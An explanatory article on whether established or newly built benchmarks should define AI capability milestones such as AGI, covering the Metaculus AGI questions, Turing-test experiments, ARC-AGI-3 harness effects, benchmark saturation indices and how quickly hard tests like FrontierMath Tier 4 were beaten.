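# Established and newly built benchmarks as definitions of AI capability milestones such as AGI

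## What a capability milestone is and how a test can define it

A capability milestone is a named level of ability that an AI system either has or has not reached. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with a human's breadth of ability. Narrower milestones include passing a professional examination, or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. People usually check whether a system has reached a milestone by giving it a test, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An established benchmark is one that researchers had published, used and criticised before anyone tied the milestone to it. A newly built benchmark is one that somebody makes for the milestone, or after the milestone has been stated.

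There is no agreed test of either kind for AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, begin their own proposal by arguing that the field lacks a clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a scholarly association, reviewed the candidate tests and found none that is generally accepted. The candidates range from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to the interactive benchmarks of the past year.

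Several groups need milestone definitions that can be checked. Forecasters cannot score a prediction about AGI without concrete criteria, though Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suspect that such criteria narrow the target enough to make the predicted dates too early. Parties to a contract need a definition when money depends on whether a milestone has been reached. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a term under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Developers need a definition when they announce results, but they do not always supply one. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI was here, he named no definition, test or threshold,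 as the AGI Society pointed out. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind prescribe stricter precautions once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, so recognising a milestone late delays those precautions.

### Three definitions in words

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" in its September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in each.

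All three sound reasonable. Would a system count as AGI if it wrote software and legal drafts better than most professionals and learned an unfamiliar video game in fewer moves than a typical player, but forgot everything when the session ended and had no body?

Whether a system meets the Charter's definition depends on how "most" is measured. Wages, hours worked and job titles would each give a different total, and much economically valuable work consists of lifting, cooking, building and nursing. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording leaves open both which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The newspaper Business Standard compared the Charter's wording with the results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026: 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. The Charter provides no basis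 for judging whether scores like these are high or low.

ARC Prize's definition is hard to test for a different reason. Because it covers "any skill", a single skill that humans can learn and a system cannot would rule the system out, but no finite list of successes could prove that it meets the definition. The definition also needs a unit of efficiency, because a system may learn a game in few moves but at great expense. If the system has forgotten the game by the next day, people will disagree about whether it acquired the skill at all.

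The comparison with a well-educated adult gives the clearest answer of the three, which is no. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills, so the system's lack of a body does not matter, but their ten areas of cognition include the lasting storage of new memories, and the system fails there. The answer is clear because they stipulate that their adult has mastered every tested area. They distinguish this adult from somebody with a college degree, and few actual graduates would probably qualify.

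In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence established the claim under only one of five families of definitions, the one based on task performance alone. It did not establish the claim under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or the learning of new skills, and the economic definitions could not be applied because data on whether AI was replacing labour were lacking. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and calls for independent raters, so the individual scores deserve little weight. The paper's more reliable point is that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves unstated which humans, tasks and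 conditions are meant.

Such choices can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor."

### The five parts of a milestone definition

Before a test can determine whether an AI system has reached a milestone, someone has to specify five things: the ability the milestone refers to, the test items, the passing threshold, the testing conditions and who judges the result. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, is a small example.

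ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system explores unfamiliar surroundings, works out how they behave, sets itself a goal and plans how to reach it. These abilities are much narrower than the ability to acquire any human skill. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organisers warned that even a saturated benchmark, one on which the best systems score at or near the maximum, would not prove AGI, because closed and predictable puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

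An item is one question or task in a test. In ARC-AGI-3, each item is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to work out what counts as winning by trying moves and watching what happens. A system's score summarizes its performance across all the items, in this case as a percentage. The choice of items strongly affects the result. Aguilera Briones observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim often chose the tasks.

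The *threshold* is the score at which the milestone counts as reached. ARC Prize publishes scores on ARC-AGI-3 without naming one that would amount to AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AGI claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a threshold for their own test, which the AGI Society includes in its survey. A system must complete at least eight of the test's ten very different tasks to provide strong evidence of generality. Anyone who sets a threshold on a total score must also decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at 100% and warn that a system could score 90% with no lasting memory.

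*The conditions of testing.* A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

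Those two figures come from different reasoning-time settings, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher. When the model runs at "high" in both harnesses, the gap is wider, 54.8% against 99.9%, and the higher-scoring run cost less than half as much (about $19,000 against $41,000). With a threshold of 90%, the same model at the same setting would have failed in one harness and passed in the other. There is reason to prefer the Standard harness for comparing models from rival companies on equal terms, and the adapter for finding out the most that Astra can do. A definition therefore has to specify which harness to use, preferably before anyone has seen the scores.

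The human baseline should be defined just as carefully, as the score of a described group of people on the same items under stated conditions. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The same system's percentage would presumably be lower if it were compared with the best tested human. The conditions should also specify which system is taking the test. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof of a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, but the AGI Society notes that a different and more capable internal model had produced it. Several models with different abilities do not together count as one general system unless the definition allows it.

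The *adjudicator* is the person or body that decides whether a system has reached the milestone. ARC Prize can certify a score on ARC-AGI-3, but nobody has the authority to declare that a system is AGI, so anyone can issue a verdict. The blog post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on a newer model from Anthropic, uses another definition (as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer) and concludes that the model is "almost" AGI. That may well describe the model fairly, but it is no use for a contract or a safety policy, which needs a yes or a no. Aguilera Briones proposes that users of any definition record who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. On this view, a financial interest makes a criterion less suitable as a public standard but does not make it false.

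### Three dates that "old" and "new" confuse

People who argue over whether to use an old test or a new one often have different dates in mind: when someone built the test, when someone tied the milestone to it, or when the developer trained the system. Suppose a company trains a model, notices that it scores very well on a ten-year-old benchmark, and announces that this benchmark defines AGI. The test existed before the model, but the company wrote the definition after it knew the result.

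No one can tie a milestone to a test before the day the test is created, although the milestone may have existed in words for years, as the Charter's has. That leaves three possible orders.

| Order of events | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test built, milestone tied to it, system trained | Anyone fitting the test, or the choice of test, to results already known | The developer knows the target and can train towards it; the items may be in the training data |
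| Test built, system trained, milestone tied to the test | The test's author fitting items to this system; the developer training for this test because the milestone depends on it | Someone can look through many old tests and pick one with a convenient result; the items may be in the training data |
| System trained, test built, milestone tied to it | The system having seen the items, if they really are new | The author can try items on the system first and keep those it passes, or those it fails; outsiders have had no time to find faults |

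Whether a test is newer than a system depends on which system is being tested. A benchmark written after one model was trained exists before its successor is trained, and by then the successor's developer has had a chance to study it. Developers also keep training a model after its first release, which makes the date of its training less clear. The date when a test is tied to a milestone is easier to fix. Aguilera Briones proposes setting the threshold in advance, recording any change, and applying changes only to later results.

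### The dilemma

The main attraction of an established benchmark is that nobody can have written it to suit a system that did not yet exist. Because it has been in use for some time, critics have been able to find its bad items, but developers have also been able to train towards it. Some do more than practise the general skill. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data highly similar or identical to the test. Training data that contains test items or close variants is said to be contaminated, which can also happen by accident when items circulate on the internet.

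A new test avoids this for a while, but whoever chooses its tasks can bias it. A developer, or someone paid by one, might choose tasks that suit the developer's product. A sceptic might just as easily collect tasks that current models happen to get wrong and define general intelligence as the ability to do them.

Contamination is easier to detect than a slanted choice of test. To check for contamination, evaluators can reword the questions or substitute similar ones and see whether the score falls, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. No such experiment exists for a slanted choice. An outsider has to know who chose the test, when they chose it, and what they had at stake, and the chooser may prefer not to publish any of this.

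Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by specifying the abilities but not the test items. Their definition lists tasks that a system must be able to do, gives examples, and lets each evaluator use the best tests available at the time. Evaluators can then replace stale items without rewriting the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two evaluators may score the same system differently, and they leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable. A forecaster or a court would find that hard to work with, because it shifts much of the discretion from the test's designer to the adjudicator.

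## Milestones tied to tests that already existed, and how they aged

In January 2020, Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy, opened a question that defined AGI by four named tests, each with a passing mark, and asked when a single system would pass them all. The early wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, says that AGI is hard to define and asks for a definition that "connects more closely with established benchmarks for various capabilities". A second question, with four harder tests, opened in August 2020. About 1,700 people have forecast on the first question and about 1,800 on the second, so these definitions have had far more scrutiny than most.

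### Two questions, eight requirements

Metaculus later renamed the January question (the "weak question" below), which is now about the first "weakly general" AI system. The August question (the "strong question") is about the "first general AI system".

| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio as well as text, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
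| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns | 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge |
| Problem solving | The 75th percentile of human students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% at the first attempt on the interview-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark |
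| Acting in a world | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

A single system has to do everything in its column. Metaculus requires the system to be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees while playing a game, so merely combining four specialist programs would not meet the milestone.

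Metaculus can resolve the weak question (declare the answer) after a direct demonstration, or after a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he picks vote. For the strong question, that vote is a third way to resolve it, with no dispute needed. Under the question's older wording, which survives in a copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, whichever of the three happens first resolves the question. The author's committee could therefore declare that a general AI system existed even if nobody had demonstrated or claimed one.

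Both questions were still open in late July 2026. By then, AI systems had far exceeded several of the eight marks, at least individually.

### A contest that ended

The weak question's first requirement refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that the businessman Hugh Loebner launched in 1990. Judges chatted by computer with a program and a person and tried to say which was which. The most human-like program won a small award each year. Loebner also offered a one-time $25,000 silver prize for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, but no program ever won it. This was the obvious choice for someone who wanted an established Turing test in 2020, because it had a name, a history and published transcripts.

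The organisers of the Loebner Prize last ran the contest in its traditional form in September 2018, sixteen months before Metaculus tied its milestone to that format. In 2019 they let the public, including schoolchildren, chat with programs that everyone knew to be programs, and they held no contest after that.

Some forecasting questions tied to existing tests never got a clear answer. In September 2021, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) attracted five forecasters, whose median answer was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous about a month after it opened, presumably because nobody was left to award the medal. An older question about the Winograd problems, Anthony's *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, asked whether that year's contest would bring significant progress. It drew forecasts from 72 people and was also resolved as ambiguous.

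The weak question avoided this problem because its wording requires a test "of the type" that would win the prize. Somebody could still recreate one, though it is unclear which version they should use. Judges had five minutes with each contestant in 2003, more than twenty minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes again in 2008 and 2009, and twenty-five from 2010. The length of the conversation matters a great deal. In the five-minute final of 2008, the program Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges, but nobody now takes that as evidence that it was nearly intelligent.

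*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 LessWrong post, reconstructs the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, each of four judges questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post remarks that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance, and a simple calculation gives the rate. If the judges cannot tell the program from the person and have to guess, the program fools each of them with probability 1/2, so the chance that it fools none or only one of the four is (1 + 4)/16, or about 31%. The weak question requires a system to pass "reliably", so anyone who recreated the test would need many more judges and would have to choose a passing mark that the Loebner rules do not supply.

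The same post argues that this is the hardest of the weak question's four requirements because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. In the author's experience, an unpractised judge could usually expose a program of the time within two minutes. That view was reasonable in 2023 but soon became outdated.

### Tests that systems passed without much effect

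In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a preregistered, randomised Turing test. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, in two windows, then said which was the person. They ran the test once with 126 undergraduates and once with 158 people recruited online, for a total of 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would be chosen as the person in half the games.

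Judges picked GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest model, over the actual human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Both models were told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 was picked 36% of the time and Llama 38%. GPT-4o, also without it, was picked 21% of the time, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%.

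The same model passed or failed depending on a paragraph of instructions. This fits an old complaint about the Loebner Prize. Steve Worswick, who wrote the program that won the 2018 contest, observed that a program that correctly states the population of Norway seems less human than one that has no idea. An assistant that is helpful, well informed and honest about being a machine will fail a Turing test unless somebody makes it worse at its ordinary job.

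Commenters on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, pointed out that Turing's prediction specified five minutes of questioning, so GPT-4.5 had passed on his terms, about 25 years later than he expected a machine to. One of them still preferred the stricter test in the Metaculus forecast. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts the wider argument into people who think language models have passed and are therefore showing signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed.

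For the weak question, the result is suggestive at best. Jones and Bergen's judges were not experts, and they had a fifth of the time that a Loebner judge had in each round, far less than the two hours in the strong question. On a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the median forecast was May 2029 in the autumn of 2025, after the experiment was public.

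The Winograd requirement aged faster and attracted less argument. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, had proposed the problems as a replacement for the Turing test because a program could not pass them by chatting evasively. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque thought that a machine would need common sense to tell which was meant. By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences had scored above 90% on the original problems. This is probably why Metaculus asked for a "robust" set and suggested WinoGrande, a larger collection filtered to remove items with statistical clues to the answer. By 2022, a specially trained model had scored above 90% on WinoGrande too.

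Hardly anyone concluded that machines had acquired common sense. The critics may have been right, or they may have changed the standard once machines met it (The Decoder, a news site discussed below, recalls the old joke that AI is whatever computers cannot do yet). Either way, passing the test did not settle the question it was meant to answer. The same thing happened with MMLU in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 met the required average by scoring above 90%, and developers have since moved to harder tests.

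### Tests that nobody has a reason to run

The SAT, the American university entrance exam, is appealing as a criterion because millions of students have taken it. In 2015 researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built a system called GeoS that answered 49% of SAT geometry questions correctly. According to ITPro's *Scientists develop AI system that can take SAT exams*, this corresponded to 500 points out of 800, about the average for an American eleventh-grader. A requirement of about 600 points was still about 100 points away. In 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4.

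That does not satisfy Metaculus's criterion, which allows a system to train on fewer than ten SAT papers but any amount of other mathematics. Some versions of the criterion in circulation leave out this limit. It was in the early wording, and Metaculus kept it when it renamed the question, so the versions without it look like abridgements rather than a change of rule. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, for example, reduces the limit to solving the paper "without explicit training". A reader of the short version would think that GPT-4 had met the requirement. Checking GPT-4 against the full version requires knowing what was in its training data, which OpenAI has not published.

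The clause limiting SAT papers in the training data is a sensible precaution against memorised answers. But developers now train on so much web text that it surely includes more than ten SAT papers, and removing them would take effort and bring no commercial return. An anonymous trader on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* predicted that nobody would bother just to satisfy Metaculus. As a result, OpenAI could not readily show that its model that proposes proofs of famous open problems meets a standard that a quarter of school leavers meet.

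In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb, jump, dodge a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, so a program that learns from its score has nothing to learn from for a long time. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing system scored zero on it. One forum commenter considers the requirement to play this game quite important and thinks the weak question would be far from AGI without it.

Programs have since explored the game thoroughly. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber presented in 2018, got well past the first level by saving promising positions and returning to them, but it needed far more practice than Metaculus allows. The limit of a hundred hours is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, while record-setting Atari programs of that period trained on billions.

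After that, interest seems to have faded. In early 2021 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) expected that by February 2023 a program would score about 1.08 million points without built-in knowledge of the game. The highest score was 43,791. The problem may have been harder than they thought, but researchers had also largely turned to language models by then. A question about learning the game in under half an hour, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was still open in August 2025.

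GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it quite plausible that a current model could learn the game within the limit, but the Metaculus question resolves only if a lab chooses to show this, or at least says publicly that it could. AI Impacts' *Atari early* shows how a different wording would have helped. In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies the timing of AI progress, asked researchers in a survey when a machine could outperform professional testers on all Atari games. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year *if it chose to*, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. AI Impacts later judged that the Atari prediction had probably come true.

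During the GPT-4 period, a commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* argued that if OpenAI could already build a system that met the criteria, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worth building.

The strong question has the same weakness, with more expensive tests. Assembling a model Ferrari would be an impressive demonstration, but robotics companies would rather show robots folding laundry or working in a warehouse. Developers have moved to newer programming tests and rarely publish APPS scores now. A two-hour Turing test would need a product that pretends to be human for the whole two hours, and a judge could expose an ordinary assistant by asking for something its safety training makes it refuse. It would be odd for a company to remove that training just to meet a forecasting question's criteria.

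### Tests whose wording changes

A milestone's definition can change even when people do run its tests. The clearest edit is to the name. The weak question originally described a system that met its requirements as "an artificial general intelligence", but now describes a system that meets the same requirements as "weakly general". The tests are no harder or easier, but a headline about the result would have to be quite different.

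The strong question opened in August 2020, before Hendrycks and his collaborators released two of its benchmarks, MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021. Its wording also specifies a "circa-2021" model kit. At least part of the present definition must therefore date from after forecasting began. Critics had had little time to find fault with MMLU or APPS when the question began relying on them.

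A later edit made the strong question's criteria easier to meet. The copy on Manifold requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average. A blog post stored by Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps dated copies of web pages, still quoted the 75% minimum after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that by 26 February 2026 the minimum had been removed and only the average remained. A system could now meet the MMLU requirement by scoring 91% in 56 of the 57 subjects and 35% in the last, which is odd for a definition of general AI.

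The edit may have had a good reason. MMLU's answer key contains mistakes, notoriously many of them in virology, and if a system must reach a minimum score in every subject, errors in one subject's key can make it fail even when its answers are right. If the edit was meant to address this, it fixed a defect, but it also made the milestone easier to reach, and forecasts made under the old rule were now judged by the new one.

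Some maintenance, such as keeping links working, is harmless. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, links to an archived version of the manufacturer's assembly guides for the model Ferrari. Someone had to maintain even that link, and the question does not close until 2100 at the earliest.

### What the forecast dates measure

Journalists and researchers often cite the medians of these two questions as the dates when forecasters expect AGI. The median is the date by which the community forecast gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached.

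| Date of the estimate | Weak question | Strong question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after GPT-4, 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
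| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |

Before 2023, the weak median fell from 2042 to 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. It has since moved later. In the nineteen months between December 2024 and July 2026, it moved by twenty-two months, so the predicted date was three months further away at the end of that period than at the start, even though AI systems had improved a great deal.

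This would be very strange if the median measured general ability. It makes more sense if forecasters had noticed that good systems were arriving but nobody was running the tests. Some forecasters may also have become more sceptical of AI, and the medians don't distinguish between the two explanations. The strong median also fluctuates. It moved eight months earlier between 26 February and 20 March 2026, and by late July it had moved back by two months.

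Concrete criteria could make the forecast dates too early, as Sarma and colleagues suspect, or too late. All the tasks are short, so a system might pass every one and still be unable to carry out a project that takes a person several weeks. The questions would then resolve before most people thought AGI had arrived. But a system that could do every office job would not resolve the strong question if it could not assemble the Ferrari.

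It is also unclear how many forecasters answer the question as written. Some surely read the criteria closely, since Metaculus scores them on those criteria, but others may enter the year in which they expect AGI as they normally use the word. A median of both groups is not a forecast of any specific event, and any argument about AGI that cites it should include the list of tests.

### How the case for old tests holds up

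The case for established tests is still serious. It rests on four premises, and the Metaculus questions are about as good a way to check those premises as anyone has.

The most important premise is that an old test commits everyone in advance, and it mostly holds. OpenAI did not write either question, and it could not have chosen these eight tests to favor a model it built years later. When Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was here, anybody could compare the claim with a list that was older than the model. But Metaculus could still rename the milestone and drop the MMLU floor, and the committee would have some discretion over what counts as "equivalent". To commit everyone, a test needs fixed wording, or at least the rule Aguilera Briones proposes, under which changes apply only to later results.

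Older tests have extensive public records, but most of the published results don't show whether a system met the milestone's conditions. The published Winograd scores came from specially trained models, while the milestone requires one general system. GPT-4's SAT score can't be used to determine how many SAT papers were in its training data, and Go-Explore used saved positions. A record kept under the milestone's conditions would be much more useful, but nobody has kept one for these eight tests as a set.

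*Critics have already found an old test's flaws.* Metaculus used the Loebner Prize in its weak question even though its flaws were known. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) recounts that the committee behind the first contest realised no program had any chance of passing Turing's original version, and so adjusted the structure and scoring. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the contest a publicity stunt. Knowledge of the flaws did help with the strong question, whose Turing test addresses them by requiring two hours of conversation, judges instructed to ask difficult questions, and pictures and sound. The request for a robust Winograd set is a similar repair. This seems to be the best practical argument for using an old test, since people can fix only the faults they know about. However, fixing them tends to produce a revised test with no record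 of its own.

Old tests differ in how well their scores can be compared across years. Loebner Prize scores are not comparable, because the organisers kept changing the time limit. The SAT changes its questions at every sitting, so comparing candidates from different years takes a good deal of statistical adjustment. MMLU scores were comparable for a few years, until the best systems bunched together near the top. Montezuma's Revenge scores are the most comparable, because the game and its rooms have not changed since 1984. Labs also seem to have less reason to revisit this requirement than any of the others.

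## Saturation: when the best systems can no longer be told apart

The bunching of the best MMLU scores is an example of saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest anyone can expect on the test. Matching human performance does not count as saturation, because systems can pass the human score and still differ from one another.

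If only the first condition holds, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best systems could not be told apart even though their scores were far below the maximum. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in 2025, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that its lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, one problem out of 48, was not statistically significant. Stagnation can end when a new kind of system arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) gave the first ARC-AGI benchmark as an example when presenting *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* at the ICML conference.

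A benchmark saturates as its items become too easy to separate the best systems. An item that every top system answers correctly adds the same amount to each of their scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) expresses this in a formula in which an item separates the best systems most sharply when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do. As systems improve, fewer items are hard enough to distinguish them, and a test of several hundred questions may end up ranking systems on a couple of dozen.

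### Putting a number on it

Akhtar and colleagues compute an index of saturation from the number of items in a test and its best and fifth-best scores, written as the fractions s₁ and s₅.

1. Any score is an estimate with some error, which shrinks as the number of items, n, grows. Akhtar and colleagues do not use n itself. They use an "effective" number of items, n^0.5, which is its square root.
2. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5].
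3. Dividing the gap between the scores by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. The index is S = exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

Suppose the best system scores 92% on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 89%. The formula uses the square root of the number of items, about 31.6, which gives a standard error of about 0.074. The gap of 0.03 is 0.41 times the standard error, so R is 0.41 and S is about 0.85, which is high saturation. If the formula used all 1,000 items, the standard error would drop to 0.013, R would rise to 2.3, and S would be about 0.005, in the lowest of the five bands. With R at 2.3, a conventional significance test would separate the first system from the fifth.

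The square root therefore has a large effect on the index. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest tests would hardly ever look saturated. This is a reasonable way to stop test size from dominating the index, but it doesn't estimate how uncertain the scores are. Scores vary with prompts and harnesses in ways that the textbook formula ignores, though probably not by enough to make 1,000 items only as informative as 32. The formula can also overstate uncertainty, because all the systems answer the same items. An unusually hard selection lowers all their scores, so comparing them item by item would usually give a smaller error.

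When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full n, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from least to most saturated changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated two tests are than for deciding whether a particular test is saturated. A contract or safety policy that took effect "when the benchmark saturates" would also have to specify the formula.

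The index also has no independent measure of the ceiling and uses the best score so far instead, so a high value can indicate either saturation or stagnation. Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, gets an index of 0.92 and has little room left for improvement, since its top five systems score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a range of five problems. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets a higher index of 0.99 although its top scores are around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves interpret as stagnation.

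### What happened to sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, taken mostly from reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. Because of the missing ceiling, these totals include cases like LiveBench.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant. The figure for the newer benchmarks matters more to anyone planning to build one for a milestone, because it shows that a benchmark can lose most of its power to rank the best systems within two years.

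When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties of the tests into one statistical model, age and number of items had the most consistent effects. They suspect that developers gradually optimise their systems for any test that stays the same, but they say their data cannot establish the cause. Older tests may simply be easier for today's systems. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because n appears in the formula, so if two tests have identical scores, the longer one gets the lower S. But a longer test can also separate systems that are closer together.

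Several supposed protections against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers fared about as well as multiple-choice tests, and a test's popularity didn't matter after accounting for its age. Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an unsaturated test, but that example quickly became outdated. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

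The most quoted finding, that private tests (whose items outsiders cannot see) resisted saturation no better than public ones, rests on only four private benchmarks out of 60. Akhtar and Reuel's conference slides list private test sets under the heading "Myth Busting". But if secrecy made no difference and every test had the same 29-in-60 chance of being highly saturated, all four would still avoid high saturation about 7% of the time, so even that result would not have been significant at the customary 5% level. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether secrecy helps. Hiding items is mainly meant to keep them out of training data, and a hidden test will still saturate if systems learn to do what it measures.

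### How long three hard tests lasted

Three recent benchmarks were meant to be hard enough to last. For Tier 4, mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent several weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a problem that a computer can mark. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that people can solve without training. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of specialist questions from across academic disciplines.

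| Test | Launch | Best score around launch | Later high score | Change of items in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% or 6% | 97.6% in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 90.4% in July 2026 (Claude Opus 5) | None known |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | About 38% around the end of 2025 | Yes. The organisers cut about 3,000 questions to 2,500 in 2025 |

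The September figure for Tier 4 comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The article puts the best launch score at about 5%, while Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for the same month. Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, but the last of them was solved after fourteen months.

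The speed of this rise is hard to measure because the set of problems changed. In January 2026 the record was 31%, or 15 of 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The June corrections came between that score and Astra's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 remaining problems, two of them public. Some of the later gain may come from the corrections, but they can hardly account for most of it, since the record had already risen about fivefold on the old set.

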